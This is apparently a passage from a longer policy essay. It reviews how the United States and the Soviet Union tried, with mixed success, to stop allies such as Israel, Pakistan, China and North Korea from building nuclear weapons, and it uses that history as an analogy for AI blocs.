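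Britain built its own bomb and then received American help. In 1958 Congress allowed the government to share weapons information with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own. This rewarded the allies that had gone furthest, which was an odd incentive for a country trying to limit the spread of the bomb. Britain qualified because it had tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, but France did not qualify. To save money, Britain then dropped its own long-range missile and planned to buy Skybolt, an American missile launched from aircraft. In late 1962 the Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt, which left Britain with no successor for its aging bomber force. That December Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris submarine missiles instead.

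Kennedy also offered Polaris to France. De Gaulle turned it down in January 1963, at the press conference where he vetoed British entry into the European Economic Community. President Johnson's administration ordered American agencies and companies not to help the French nuclear force, and it held up sales of advanced computers to French weapons laboratories. But the United States also supplied the tanker aircraft that French bombers needed to reach the Soviet Union. France tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968, eleven years after Britain. The American embargo probably accounts for part of that gap, though French designers also struggled with the physics.

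Today, as Lanoszka notes, only France can maintain its weapons without American technology. The United States therefore gained more leverage over Britain by helping it than it gained over France by refusing to help. That leverage came too late to prevent a British bomb, and the United States has not tried to use it to make Britain give up its weapons.

### Kennedy's demands on Israel

France also helped Israel, supplying a reactor and an underground reprocessing plant at Dimona, in the Negev desert, from 1957. American officials discovered the reactor two months before Kennedy took office in January 1961.

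The United States had no defense treaty with Israel. In December 1962 Kennedy privately told Foreign Minister Golda Meir that the United States would support Israel "in case of an invasion" but also needed good relations with other countries in the region. By then American scientists had toured Dimona twice. Cohen and Burr's *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* describes the tours as stage-managed.

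In January 1963 American intelligence analysts estimated that the reactor, at full power, could produce enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. Israel would also need a plant to separate the plutonium, and the analysts had no evidence on whether it had one. Israeli officials had said in 1961 that they planned to build one and in 1962 that they had no plans to. In 1964 they told American visitors that they had merely postponed it.

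That April, Kennedy demanded two American visits a year. Israel could get the most weapons-grade plutonium by removing fuel every six months, which an annual visit might miss. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion avoided answering. When Egypt, Syria and Iraq signed a declaration calling for the "liberation of Palestine," he wrote to Kennedy of "another Holocaust" and asked for a security guarantee. Kennedy refused because he thought a guarantee would damage American relations with the Arab states, but he was still asking Ben-Gurion to give up what the National Security Archive calls an "indispensable insurance policy."

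In his final letter to Ben-Gurion, Kennedy warned that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if the United States could not get reliable information about Dimona. Ben-Gurion resigned before the ambassador could deliver the letter, so in early July Kennedy sent a nearly identical one to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol. The National Security Archive points out that the demand had no precedent. The United States had not helped build Dimona, and Israel had broken no law or agreement. Unlike later presidents dealing with Taiwan, Kennedy had no reactor contract to cancel or fuel shipments to stop. France was also Israel's main arms supplier at the time.

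Eshkol took more than six weeks to reply. He accepted regular visits in principle but did not commit to two a year. Kennedy was killed that November, so nobody knows whether he would have carried out his threat, though it did get American scientists back into Dimona.

### What the visitors missed

The Americans visited Dimona once a year from 1964 to 1969. Algie Wells, an official at the US Atomic Energy Commission, had seen the main weakness beforehand. The visitors would not have the records they needed to account for Dimona's nuclear material, so they could not assure anyone that Israel was not using it for weapons. James Spain, a State Department planner, had raised the more "disquieting thought" that the visitors might find nothing at Dimona while Israel built a bomb somewhere else.

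In fact the reprocessing plant was at Dimona, several floors underground. According to later accounts, the Israelis walled off the elevators to it before the Americans arrived. The National Security Archive reports that most of Johnson's officials believed Israel had no plans to produce plutonium for weapons. But after talking to Israeli scientists, Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told American diplomats in Tel Aviv that he was nearly certain a weapons project had begun.

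The visits may even have done harm, because a clean report made it easier for officials to avoid pressing Israel harder. American teams had only a guided tour of Dimona once a year, and even in Taiwan, where they had unlimited access on paper, they missed things for years. The National Security Archive concludes that the visits did little to prevent or deter the Israeli program.

### The understanding of 1969

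In 1965 Israel promised the United States in writing that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Three years later, while negotiating to buy American Phantom fighter-bombers, Ambassador Yitzhak Rabin explained that Israel did not consider a weapon introduced until someone had tested or announced it. On that reading, Israel could have a bomb without breaking its promise. Johnson sold the aircraft without making Israel join the NPT.

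Some of President Nixon's officials wanted to withhold the Phantoms until Israel gave firmer commitments. The jets gave the United States leverage, because France had stopped supplying Israel with combat aircraft in 1967. But Kissinger, now Nixon's adviser, doubted that the United States could make Israel give up a weapon it already had or nearly had. He thought the minimum American aim might be to keep the weapon from becoming publicly known.

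Nixon and Meir, by then prime minister, met alone on September 26, 1969, and no record of the conversation has surfaced. Historians have reconstructed the understanding from what each government did next. Israel did not openly test a weapon or declare that it had one, and the United States ended the visits and stopped pressing Israel to join the NPT. *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, by Or Rabinowitz, treats this as one of several informal deals in which American governments turned a "blind eye" to friendly countries' programs as long as those countries did not test.

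Park Chung-hee and his close associates looked to Israel and hoped that the Americans would come to accept a South Korean program too, according to Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*. In 1979, Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy on nonproliferation, warned the president that the United States was already open to the charge of having acquiesced in Israel's case. Smith wrote that making another exception, for Pakistan, would "drain most of the consistency" out of the policy, and Carter agreed.

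### Pakistan and the French plant

Pakistan was a formal ally. It signed a defense agreement with the United States in 1954, joined two American-backed pacts, and received more than $700 million in military grants from 1955 to 1965, as LePoer reports in *Pakistan-U.S. Relations* (2001). But the United States wanted a partner against the Soviet Union, while Pakistan wanted protection from India. When Pakistan fought India in 1965 and again in 1971, the United States suspended military aid to both sides. Pakistan lost the 1971 war, and its eastern half became Bangladesh. Weeks later Pakistan's new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, told the country's top nuclear scientists to build a bomb within three years.

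In 1973 Pakistan began talks with a French company about a reprocessing plant. After India's nuclear test the next year, Pakistan asked the United States for a security guarantee and did not get one. President Ford lifted the embargo on arms sales in February 1975, but few weapons followed. He wrote to Bhutto in March 1976 asking him to consider giving up the plant, and that August the administration offered 100 A-7 attack aircraft in exchange, but Bhutto refused.

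Ford's administration did not press Bhutto as hard as it had pressed Park. Kissinger withheld the A-7s but not other military aid, and he told colleagues that "Non-proliferation is not our only objective in South Asia." Pakistan also had much less to lose than South Korea. Kissinger saw that threatening to cut off its American weapons would have little effect, because it was receiving so few.

The Carter administration first considered a larger trade. In April 1977 Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, proposed offering Bhutto fighter aircraft, economic aid, reactor fuel and help paying for a French power reactor. Carter was skeptical of most of it. In July General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq overthrew Bhutto, and in September the United States quietly cut off development aid because of the reprocessing deal.

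The French, who had their own doubts, proposed changing the plant so that it would produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium unsuitable for a bomb. Zia refused, which convinced them that he wanted a weapon, and President Giscard d'Estaing cancelled the contract in 1978. That October the United States told Pakistan that American aid could resume. It had $37 million in development agreements and $40 million in food aid ready, and was considering another $40 million in food aid, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010).

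In return for restoring aid, American officials had wanted Pakistan to promise, at least privately, that it would not reprocess fuel. Agha Shahi, Zia's foreign minister, replied that Pakistan had an "unfettered right to do what it wishes." The Americans restored the aid anyway, saying they assumed Pakistan did not intend to develop a nuclear capability. US Embassy Paris (1978) reported that a member of Giscard's staff had already told them Pakistan was looking for another country to help finish the plant.

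### The centrifuges

Pakistan already had a second route to the bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, had stolen centrifuge designs from Urenco, the European enrichment company. His purchasing agents then bought the parts from ordinary industrial firms in several countries.

American analysts were watching for plutonium. A CIA study of April 1978 estimated that even a crude Pakistani device was "many years away" and did not cover centrifuges. The British learned that Khan's network was buying inverters, which control the electricity supply to centrifuges. The Wilson Center judged a diplomatic appeal about these purchases that November "too little, too late," and Pakistan soon learned to make its own inverters.

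Supplier cooperation had been fairly easy when Pakistan needed one large plant from one French company. It was much harder to organize against thousands of small purchases, many for equipment that also had innocent uses.

In January 1979 the American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, showed Zia satellite photographs of the enrichment plant at Kahuta. Zia called the information "absolutely ridiculous" and invited American experts to visit any site they liked. When Hummel tried to accept, the foreign ministry said Pakistan would not admit inspectors because India refused them too. Christopher flew in that March to warn Zia and Shahi that American law might require an end to aid. According to Hummel, the two men did not deny the effort to build a bomb but refused to stop it.

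The Symington amendment of 1976 prohibited economic and military aid to countries that received enrichment technology without appropriate safeguards. Carter's officials had considered asking Congress to soften it because Iran was in revolution and Communists had taken power in Afghanistan. But the State Department's legal adviser found a clear violation, and on April 6, 1979, the United States announced that it was suspending aid to Pakistan. The law blocked only new commitments, so Pakistan could still receive money already committed.

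Two State Department officials had suggested a $290 million package of military and economic aid to win Zia over. Colleagues rejected the idea, partly because Congress would never pay a country so plainly building a bomb. Hummel thought only a guarantee against Indian attack might work, and neither Ford nor Carter would give one. Smith toured Europe to ask other aid donors to pressure Pakistan and found "little enthusiasm."

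By June 1979 the State Department had decided that its efforts to reverse Pakistan's enrichment program had "reached a dead end." It would try instead to keep Pakistan from testing a bomb or passing the technology to others. This change came six months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which is often blamed for it.

### Afghanistan and the aid package

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's territory to send weapons to the Afghan resistance. In January 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Deng Xiaoping that the United States would set the nuclear issue aside "for the time being." Carter offered Pakistan $400 million in economic and security aid, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts."

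In September 1981 President Reagan's administration agreed to give Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid over five years. Congress then let the president waive the Symington amendment for Pakistan for six years. Much of the aid was credit for military purchases, which Pakistan did not have to repay. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) ranks this military aid program third in size, after those for Israel and Egypt. The package also came with a sale of F-16 fighters.

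Reagan's officials argued that generous aid could help restrain Pakistan, which might lose interest in nuclear weapons if it had enough conventional ones to feel safe. The State Department's own intelligence analysts doubted this, writing in March 1981 that "Pakistan will not give up this program." The aid also didn't include a promise to defend Pakistan against India, which Pakistan had wanted all along.

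In July 1982 Reagan sent General Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to tell Zia that the United States knew Pakistani agents were ordering parts for nuclear weapons abroad. Zia denied everything. Walters concluded that Zia either did not know the facts or was the "most superb and patriotic liar" he had ever met. That December Reagan gave Zia a list of limits. Pakistan was not to assemble or test a device, transfer the technology, violate safeguards, or reprocess spent fuel outside them. In 1984 Reagan added a ban on enriching uranium above 5 percent.

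Pakistan crossed the last limit within two years. Kenneth Adelman, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote in June 1986 that Pakistan had enriched enough uranium for at least one device. He wanted Reagan to make Zia choose between the enrichment program and American aid, and thought Zia might well choose the aid. The administration never gave Zia that choice. An ultimatum in 1982 or 1986 would have threatened billions of dollars in aid, far more than Carter had cut off in 1979, when the United States needed Pakistan less.

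### The Pressler certifications

Congress was less willing to overlook the evidence. In 1985 Senator John Glenn wanted the president to certify, as a condition of aid, that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon. The administration backed a weaker amendment, named after Senator Larry Pressler, which required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would reduce the risk of its getting one. *The correct narrative on Pressler*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, maintains that the Americans told Pakistan about the amendment beforehand and led it to expect certification for as long as the aid package lasted.

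Pakistan could have the means to build a bomb and still not "possess" one. In 1986 the State Department believed that Kahuta could produce enough uranium for several devices a year, but still assessed that Pakistan did not have one. Reagan certified that it did not, and the United States and Pakistan agreed on another $4 billion in aid over six years.

The Reagan administration had reason not to look too closely at Pakistan's nuclear program. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reports that officials feared that if Pakistan told them the truth, they would be unable to certify and the aid would stop. Burr's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (2015) reports that an arms control official suspected the State Department of influencing the trial of Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani whom customs agents had arrested in 1984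 for trying to buy nuclear weapons technology.

In July 1987 customs agents arrested another Pakistani, Arshad Pervez, for trying to buy supplies for Kahuta. Adelman wanted to cut aid, arguing that anything less would look like "business as usual," according to the National Security Archive (2013). Reagan certified again, even after a court convicted Pervez. Congress let the Symington waiver lapse for a while, then renewed it for two and a half years instead of the six Reagan had requested.

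The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush said he could not make the certification, and the United States stopped all military aid and most economic aid. It also kept F-16s that Pakistan had ordered, including 28 that Pakistan had paid $658 million for. For eight years Pakistan got neither the aircraft nor a refund. In December 1998 the United States agreed to pay $324.6 million and supply $140 million in goods.

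The Pressler amendment thus took effect after Pakistan could make a bomb and the United States no longer needed Pakistan's help. India tested nuclear weapons on May 11 and 13, 1998, and Pakistan followed on May 28. President Clinton imposed additional sanctions, which Frontline's *U.S. Legislation on Pakistan (1990-2004)* lists. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States needed Pakistan for another war in Afghanistan and waived the nuclear sanctions. Pakistan was soon due to receive well over a billion dollars in American aid.

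### Whether pressure delayed or hid the programs

Rabinowitz and Miller (2015) argue in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* that the United States tried to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from building nuclear weapons and, when that failed, tried to prevent further steps such as testing. They reject the common view that it did little about these programs. Bell (2023) goes further and counts the deals that kept these arsenals out of sight among the successes of American policy.

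There is a fairly good case that Pakistan's program was delayed. In December 1975, American analysts thought Pakistan might have a plutonium device as early as 1978 if it got a reprocessing plant. France cancelled the sale of the plant, which closed that route, and Pakistan did not have enough enriched uranium for a weapon until the mid-1980s. But the 1978 date was a worst case. The same analysts estimated 1978 for Taiwan and 1979 for South Korea, and neither ever built a bomb. American officials also believed that export controls set back Pakistan's centrifuge program, but nobody has shown by how much. The United States used much of the time it gained to arm the Afghan resistance.

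It is harder to say whether American pressure kept Pakistan from testing. In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig told a senator that the United States would "in all probability" cut off aid after a test, so Zia had billions of dollars to lose. But Pakistan held off for more than seven years after most of the aid had stopped, and tested only after India did. Shahi had told the Americans in 1979 that the value of a nuclear capability lay "in its possession, not in its use." If Pakistan's government believed this, it had little need to test, whether or not it was receiving American aid.

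Israel's secrecy probably had some value. Arab leaders found an unannounced arsenal easier to tolerate, and the United States could keep promoting the NPT without openly defending an exception. But keeping the arsenal quiet was a much smaller aim than Kennedy's, and Israel had its own reasons for doing so.

Harder pressure on Pakistan might still have failed. Cleary thinks it would have improved the chances of success but admits it could have had unintended consequences. After 1971, Pakistani leaders regarded the bomb as a matter of national survival. They also had support from China, which sold Pakistan arms and, according to intelligence the Americans received in 1982, had helped with weapon design.

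Of these limits, Reagan's ban on transferring the technology mattered most to the rest of the world. Khan's network had developed by buying parts for Kahuta, and the Americans had been tracking its purchases since the late 1970s. The network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

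## The Soviet Union's allies and the bargain between the two leaders

The claim that two AI blocs would be safer than many independent powers assumes that both leaders can restrain their allies. The Soviet Union had mixed success in stopping its allies' nuclear weapons programs. Lanoszka lists only three Soviet allies that sought the bomb, China, North Korea and Romania, but the first two got it. China had learned much of what it knew from the Soviet Union, and it apparently later helped Pakistan design its bomb.

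### Helping China, then stopping

In early 1950, while China and the Soviet Union were negotiating an alliance, Joseph Stalin showed Mao Zedong a film about the first Soviet atomic test and hinted that Soviet weapons could protect China. Mao wanted China to have its own nuclear weapons. From 1954, the Soviet Union supported officially peaceful nuclear research in China by supplying a reactor and a particle accelerator and helping to look for uranium.

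*Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses Chinese and Russian archives to explain why Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, went further. In June 1957 Khrushchev survived an attempt by party rivals to remove him. He needed the support of other Communist leaders, and Mao gave it promptly. On October 15 the Soviet Union signed an agreement to give China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and sample missiles. Khrushchev needed Mao's political support, whereas the United States had dealt with an ally, Park Chung-hee, who needed its loans and troops.

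Soviet help to the Chinese program had limits. Visiting weapon designers could lecture only on their own part of a 1951 bomb, and the first missiles the Soviets supplied were a type their army had already retired. Even so, many Soviet specialists worked on the program, with counts ranging from 640 to more than 1,000.

In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island that Taiwan's government held just off the Chinese coast, without consulting the Soviet Union. Khrushchev felt obliged to declare publicly that Soviet nuclear weapons protected China. This was close to the entrapment that Snyder described. During the fighting an American-made Sidewinder missile landed unexploded in China, and Soviet officials asked to examine it. The Chinese put them off for months and then handed over the missile without its heat sensor.

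Khrushchev began to stall on the model bomb. His officials asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom for it, then found fault with the storeroom's security. According to a later Russian account, the model sat in guarded railcars for about half a year. On June 20, 1959, the Soviet party leadership approved a letter suspending the delivery, which it said could wreck talks with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban. The Soviet leaders offered to reconsider in two years, arguing that China would lose nothing by waiting because it would need at least that long to produce bomb material.

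They meant this as a warning and went on supplying other military technology. But Mao's government decided to finish the work alone and named its first bomb project "596" after the year and month of the refusal. As the quarrel worsened, the Soviet Union called its specialists home. The last nuclear industry specialists had left by August 23, 1960, taking important blueprints with them. China had completed only nine of the thirty nuclear projects the Soviet Union had promised to help build, and had to shut down nine others for lack of Soviet equipment.

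China tested a bomb on October 16, 1964. Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal slowed the program and may have strengthened Mao's determination. They also conclude that China could not have tested in 1964 without the earlier aid. Khrushchev had said much the same to visiting Japanese legislators two weeks before the test. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called the refusal of the model bomb a "blunder," because it came too late to stop the project and left the Soviet Union without leverage.

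The criticism seems right. The United States stopped South Korea before the French reprocessing plant arrived, whereas the Soviet Union helped China start building a whole nuclear industry and then withheld some of the last parts. Khrushchev also had little else to threaten China with, since Mao had little interest in Soviet nuclear protection.

### Reactors and fuel in Eastern Europe

The Soviet Union was more careful with its European allies. *North Korea's Efforts to Acquire Nuclear Technology and Nuclear Weapons* (Szalontai and Radchenko, 2006) describes how the Soviet Union controlled their nuclear work through the type of reactor it sold. The standard model ran on enriched uranium, which the customer had to get from the Soviet Union, and produced plutonium that was harder to use in a weapon than plutonium from natural-uranium reactors. The Soviet Union generally took back the spent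 fuel, so its allies did not build up a stock they could reprocess. The United States spent much of the 1980s trying to get a similar arrangement for Taiwan's research reactor.

Soviet officials chose their nuclear customers for loyalty and technical ability at least as much as for their attitude to the NPT. In 1976 they agreed to build two power reactors in Cuba, which refused to sign the treaty. In 1983 they turned down Vietnam, which had joined it the year before.

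Control of fuel was probably only one reason this worked. Soviet troops had invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, so East European leaders knew that defiance could lead to invasion. Many of them also relied on the Soviet Union to stay in power and may never have wanted a bomb. The United States had no comparable hold over South Korea or West Germany.

Romania had more freedom and followed its own foreign and economic policies. Its leaders asked the Soviet Union for a power plant in 1965. When the Soviet Union declined to build it, they turned to Britain, then to the United States and Canada. Romania ratified the NPT in 1970 and began building a nuclear power plant with Canadian help in 1980. Western governments had reason to encourage a Communist country that kept its distance from Moscow, and their help weakened Soviet control over Romania's nuclear program.

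In 1985, under the dictator Nicolae Ceausescu, Romanian scientists secretly separated about a tenth of a gram of plutonium. The government that replaced his disclosed the experiment to the IAEA in 1992. The amount was about one eighty-thousandth of the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold, and it does not prove that Romania was close to a weapon. But the experiment was reprocessing, and neither the inspectors nor the treaty had prevented it.

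### North Korea

North Korea could turn to China whenever it quarreled with the Soviet Union. In 1959 the Soviet Union agreed to help North Korea set up a nuclear research center, and construction of a small reactor began there in the early 1960s, as North Korea was siding with China against Moscow. The Soviet ambassador was already discussing nonproliferation with the North Korean foreign minister in August 1962, according to the Cold War International History Project's *The History of North Korean Attitudes Toward Nuclear Weapons* (2005).

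For two decades Soviet leaders refused to build North Korea a power reactor. They distrusted its ruler, Kim Il Sung, and his diplomats gave them reason to stay wary. In February 1976 two North Koreans told Hungarian diplomats that their country already had nuclear-tipped missiles. This was untrue, and Szalontai and Radchenko suggest it was meant to frighten the great powers into dealing with Korea. By 1979 Hungarian diplomats had concluded that North Korea secretly planned to produce nuclear weapons.

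The refusals kept Kim from getting Soviet power reactors, but as a result he did not depend on Soviet fuel for electricity. North Korea could not yet enrich uranium, so it built its own reactor at Yongbyon, north of the capital, to run on natural uranium. This type of reactor produces very good weapons plutonium.

In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union was isolated and wanted better relations with Kim. In December 1985 it agreed to supply four power reactors, and North Korea joined the NPT the same month. Radchenko (2015), in *Russia's Policy in the Run-Up to the First North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, describes joining the treaty as a condition of the sale, but the Hungarian reports show that the two sides had reached preliminary terms by February 1985. Soviet leaders seem to have decided to help first and then pressed for the treaty, partly to avoid international criticism and partly because they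 hoped it would restrain an ally they could not control.

The treaty required North Korea to sign a safeguards agreement within eighteen months, but North Korea took more than six years. In the meantime it lost the Soviet Union as its protector. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, wanted trade and investment from South Korea and recognized its government in 1990. When his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went to Pyongyang that September to explain, Kim refused to see him. The North Korean foreign minister told Shevardnadze that his country would now concentrate on getting its own nuclear deterrent and would leave the NPT.

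Russia's new leaders were harsher. In September 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, Deputy Foreign Minister Georgii Kunadze told the North Korean ambassador that Russia would stop work on the power plant, end military cooperation and possibly cut off oil unless North Korea signed the safeguards agreement. Russia also hoped this hard line would help it get South Korean credits. In November 1992, President Boris Yeltsin said in Seoul that Russia would not help North Korea in a war.

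North Korea signed the agreement in January 1992. Radchenko thinks it may have been responding less to Russian threats than to American concessions, such as the removal of American nuclear weapons from South Korea and the cancellation of a large military exercise. The United States and South Korea then announced that the exercise would resume in 1993, and inspectors demanded access to more sites. On March 12, 1993, North Korea declared that it would withdraw from the NPT. Russia suspended nuclear cooperation in response. Kunadze estimated that the suspension would cost Russia $185,000 in fuel sales, which suggests that Russia had little nuclear trade left to withhold.

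The loss of Soviet protection probably strengthened Kim's ambition to build a bomb, but North Korea's nuclear program had begun before that loss. The Moscow Times' *Clue to North Korea Nuke Ability* says the head of the KGB reported in February 1990, months before the Soviet Union recognized South Korea, that North Korea had finished developing its first nuclear device. He may have been wrong, because in mid-1993 the Russian foreign ministry had no information that North Korea possessed nuclear weapons. Still, the Yongbyon reactor and the Hungarian warnings both came before the break with the Soviet Union.

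Radchenko considers the early 1990s a missed opportunity. He thinks Russia should have kept talking to Kim and eased his fears instead of issuing ultimatums, though he admits Kim might have pursued the bomb whatever Russia did. Gerzhoy's argument about West Germany supports Radchenko's view, since Kunadze and Yeltsin made threats but offered no renewed protection.

North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. 38 North's *Tracing Russian Linkages in North Korea's Expanding Nuclear Complex* (2026) puts its arsenal at more than 50 warheads, while NCNK's *Comprehensive But Not Limitless* puts it at about 100. North Korea is also a close partner of Russia again. NCNK doubts that Russia would openly help with the nuclear arsenal, but 38 North finds the details of technology transfers between the two countries unclear.

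### The bargain over the NPT

In the 1960s Soviet leaders worried more about a West German bomb than about an Asian one. In Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of scholarly reviews, the historian Leopoldo Nuti quotes a Soviet diplomat who said the NPT was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The diplomat thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one could start a third world war.

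The United States also wanted a treaty. The Soviet Union objected to the Multilateral Force, a NATO fleet. After President Johnson's administration dropped the fleet, the two governments could agree on Article I, in which the nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. This ruled out giving West Germany control of warheads through a NATO fleet, but the United States could keep its own weapons in West Germany, under American custody, and go on discussing nuclear strategy with its allies. Each leader got something it wanted without giving up its alliance.

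The United States and the Soviet Union still needed other countries to sign the treaty. The Carnegie Endowment points out that nobody could force those countries to give up the right to build nuclear weapons, so the rules had to serve their interests too. That is one reason the treaty protects peaceful nuclear energy.

Each leader then tried to persuade its own allies to join. American officials lobbied West Germany and Japan. Soviet officials asked the North Koreans whether they wanted Japan to have nuclear weapons, but this did not persuade them.

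### The collusion argument

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the two leaders worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, including to their own allies. They call this collusion because the leaders reached their understanding privately, sometimes disguised it, and acted against the interests of particular states.

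Coe and Vaynman's theory combines two common explanations of the NPT. One is that the treaty is a cartel the superpowers imposed on everyone else. The other is that it is a bargain in which most countries gave up the bomb in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. Coe and Vaynman use a game-theoretic model, which describes mathematically how each side's best choice depends on what the others do, to argue that neither explanation is enough on its own.

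Most states, they argue, would rather few countries had nuclear weapons than many, so they will give up their own if they expect their rivals to do the same. A few states want the bomb anyway. If they get it, their neighbors have less reason to hold back and the arrangement may collapse, so someone has to coerce those few. Coercion takes a lot of resources, but the superpowers can manage it as long as most countries comply voluntarily.

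A bloc leader that punishes an ally while its rival does nothing also risks letting the rival win over the resentful ally or help its own allies get the bomb. By colluding, the two leaders share the burden of coercion and protect themselves from such exploitation. The West's willingness to sell reactors to Romania is a mild example of this problem.

Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s but still saw advantages in letting selected allies have nuclear weapons. In their account, both leaders changed their minds after France's quarrels with NATO and China's with the Soviet Union showed how troublesome a nuclear-armed ally could be. The two leaders then pressured states that would not join the treaty, responded together to suspicious nuclear activity, and avoided helping or reassuring governments that wanted the bomb. Coe and Vaynman also tested their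 theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

The reviewers in Maddux admire the article but raise several objections. Nuti doubts that unruly allies caused the change. He thinks the main cause was that each superpower could now destroy the other, so both wanted above all a stable Europe, which a nuclear-armed West Germany would endanger most. He sees cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons as partly a result of better relations rather than their cause.

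Nuti also stresses that both leaders opposed proliferation selectively. The Soviet Union did not criticize India's nuclear test in 1974, because West Germany had already signed the NPT and a nuclear-armed India might help balance China. After invading Afghanistan, the Soviet Union was willing to tolerate an Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear sites, while the United States was sending Pakistan aid. In his view, both leaders pursued nonproliferation only when nothing more urgent was at stake.

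Elisabeth Roehrlich, another historian, asks how the theory accounts for earlier cooperation, since the two governments had helped create the IAEA by 1957 and signed a partial test ban in 1963. Julia Macdonald, a political scientist, notes that the model was built for a world with two superpowers and asks whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did.

Nuti's explanation fits Soviet behavior better. Khrushchev came to regret his generosity to China, but the treaty did little to restrain China, which already had the bomb and did not sign. Moscow instead gained a restriction on West Germany. Coe and Vaynman are more persuasive about why the arrangement lasted, because each leader had reason to fear that acting alone would let the other take advantage.

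### Bloc structure or a shared interest

Rivalry between the two blocs helped spread nuclear technology in the 1950s, well before their leaders agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States offered friendly countries research reactors and training under a program called Atoms for Peace, and the Soviet Union did not want to seem less generous. In 1956 it began building a research reactor in Yugoslavia to win that country back to its side, and in 1957 it promised one to Egypt after France and the United States had helped Israel. The existence of two blocs therefore does not explain the change of policy in the 1960s, which most plausibly came from a shared fear of nuclear war, centered on West Germany.

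The blocs still mattered because they gave the two leaders the means to act on that interest. Szalontai and Radchenko conclude that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly agreed that neither Korea should have nuclear weapons. The Americans succeeded in the South, which had no other protector powerful enough to replace them. The Soviet Union failed in the North partly because China, by then its rival for leadership of the Communist side, gave Kim an alternative and so greatly weakened Soviet influence over North Korea.

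Experience since the Cold War also suggests that nonproliferation does not always need two leaders. In 1995 American diplomats got the members of the NPT to extend it indefinitely. According to *A Subtle Call to Greatness*, the two superpowers together had been unable to do this. However, getting agreement at a conference is easier than stopping a determined government. The United States and Russia both opposed a North Korean bomb in the early 1990s, but by then Russia had little influence left in Pyongyang.

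Two strong leaders can fail too if they no longer want the same thing. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition among the United States, Russia and China is eroding the nonproliferation system that superpower cooperation once supported. The two Cold War leaders were also bitter rivals, but they wanted nearly the same outcome for West Germany. The United States could give the Soviet Union what it wanted by dropping a planned fleet that most of NATO had never much liked.

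## What separated success from failure

The United States stopped the nuclear weapons programs of South Korea and Taiwan but not those of France, Israel or Pakistan, and the Soviet Union lost control of China and North Korea. West Germany renounced nuclear weapons but kept the means to make material for them. Eight cases are too few to isolate a single cause, but comparing them rules out some simple explanations.

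| Case | Dependence on the leader | Stage when the leader found out | Supplier cooperation | Means of checking | Leader's competing aims | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1974–76 | High: troops, loans, reactors | French plant under negotiation | Good: Canada and France helped | Embassy, US forces, IAEA | Few | Gave up the plant in 1976 |
| Taiwan, 1966–88 | High: reactor fuel, arms, trade | Plans and small research plants | Mostly good, but new sellers kept appearing | US visits, IAEA, a CIA informant | Better relations with China, which favored pressure | Closed in 1988 after several relapses |
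| West Germany, 1957–69 | High for defense, low for money | Early joint project with France and Italy | Little needed: strong industry of its own | US forces, Euratom | Keeping it in NATO | Signed the NPT, kept both routes to bomb material |
| France, 1954–60 | Low | Its own plutonium program, by 1957 | Little needed | None | Defense of Western Europe | Tested in 1960 |
| Israel, 1960–69 | Low until 1967 | French-supplied reactor, found in 1960 | None: France was the supplier | One guided tour a year | Relations with Arab states | Crude weapon by about 1967 |
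| Pakistan, 1974–90 | Low in the 1970s, much aid in the 1980s | French plant on order, centrifuges later | Good for the plant, poor for centrifuge parts | Satellites, other intelligence | War in Afghanistan | Able to build a bomb by the late 1980s |
| China (Soviet ally), 1957–60 | High for technology, low politically | Soviet Union helped from the start | Soviet Union was the supplier | Soviet specialists on site | Khrushchev needed Mao's support | Tested in 1964 |
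| North Korea (Soviet ally), 1985–93 | Falling, with China as an alternative | Building its own reactor | Little needed | No full inspections until 1992 | Money from South Korea | Tested in 2006 |

Dependence on the United States comes closest to explaining the outcomes. South Korea and Taiwan relied on it for credit or reactor fuel as well as protection, and neither could find a replacement. Early detection helped but was not enough, since the Americans found Israel's reactor about six years before Israel had a weapon.

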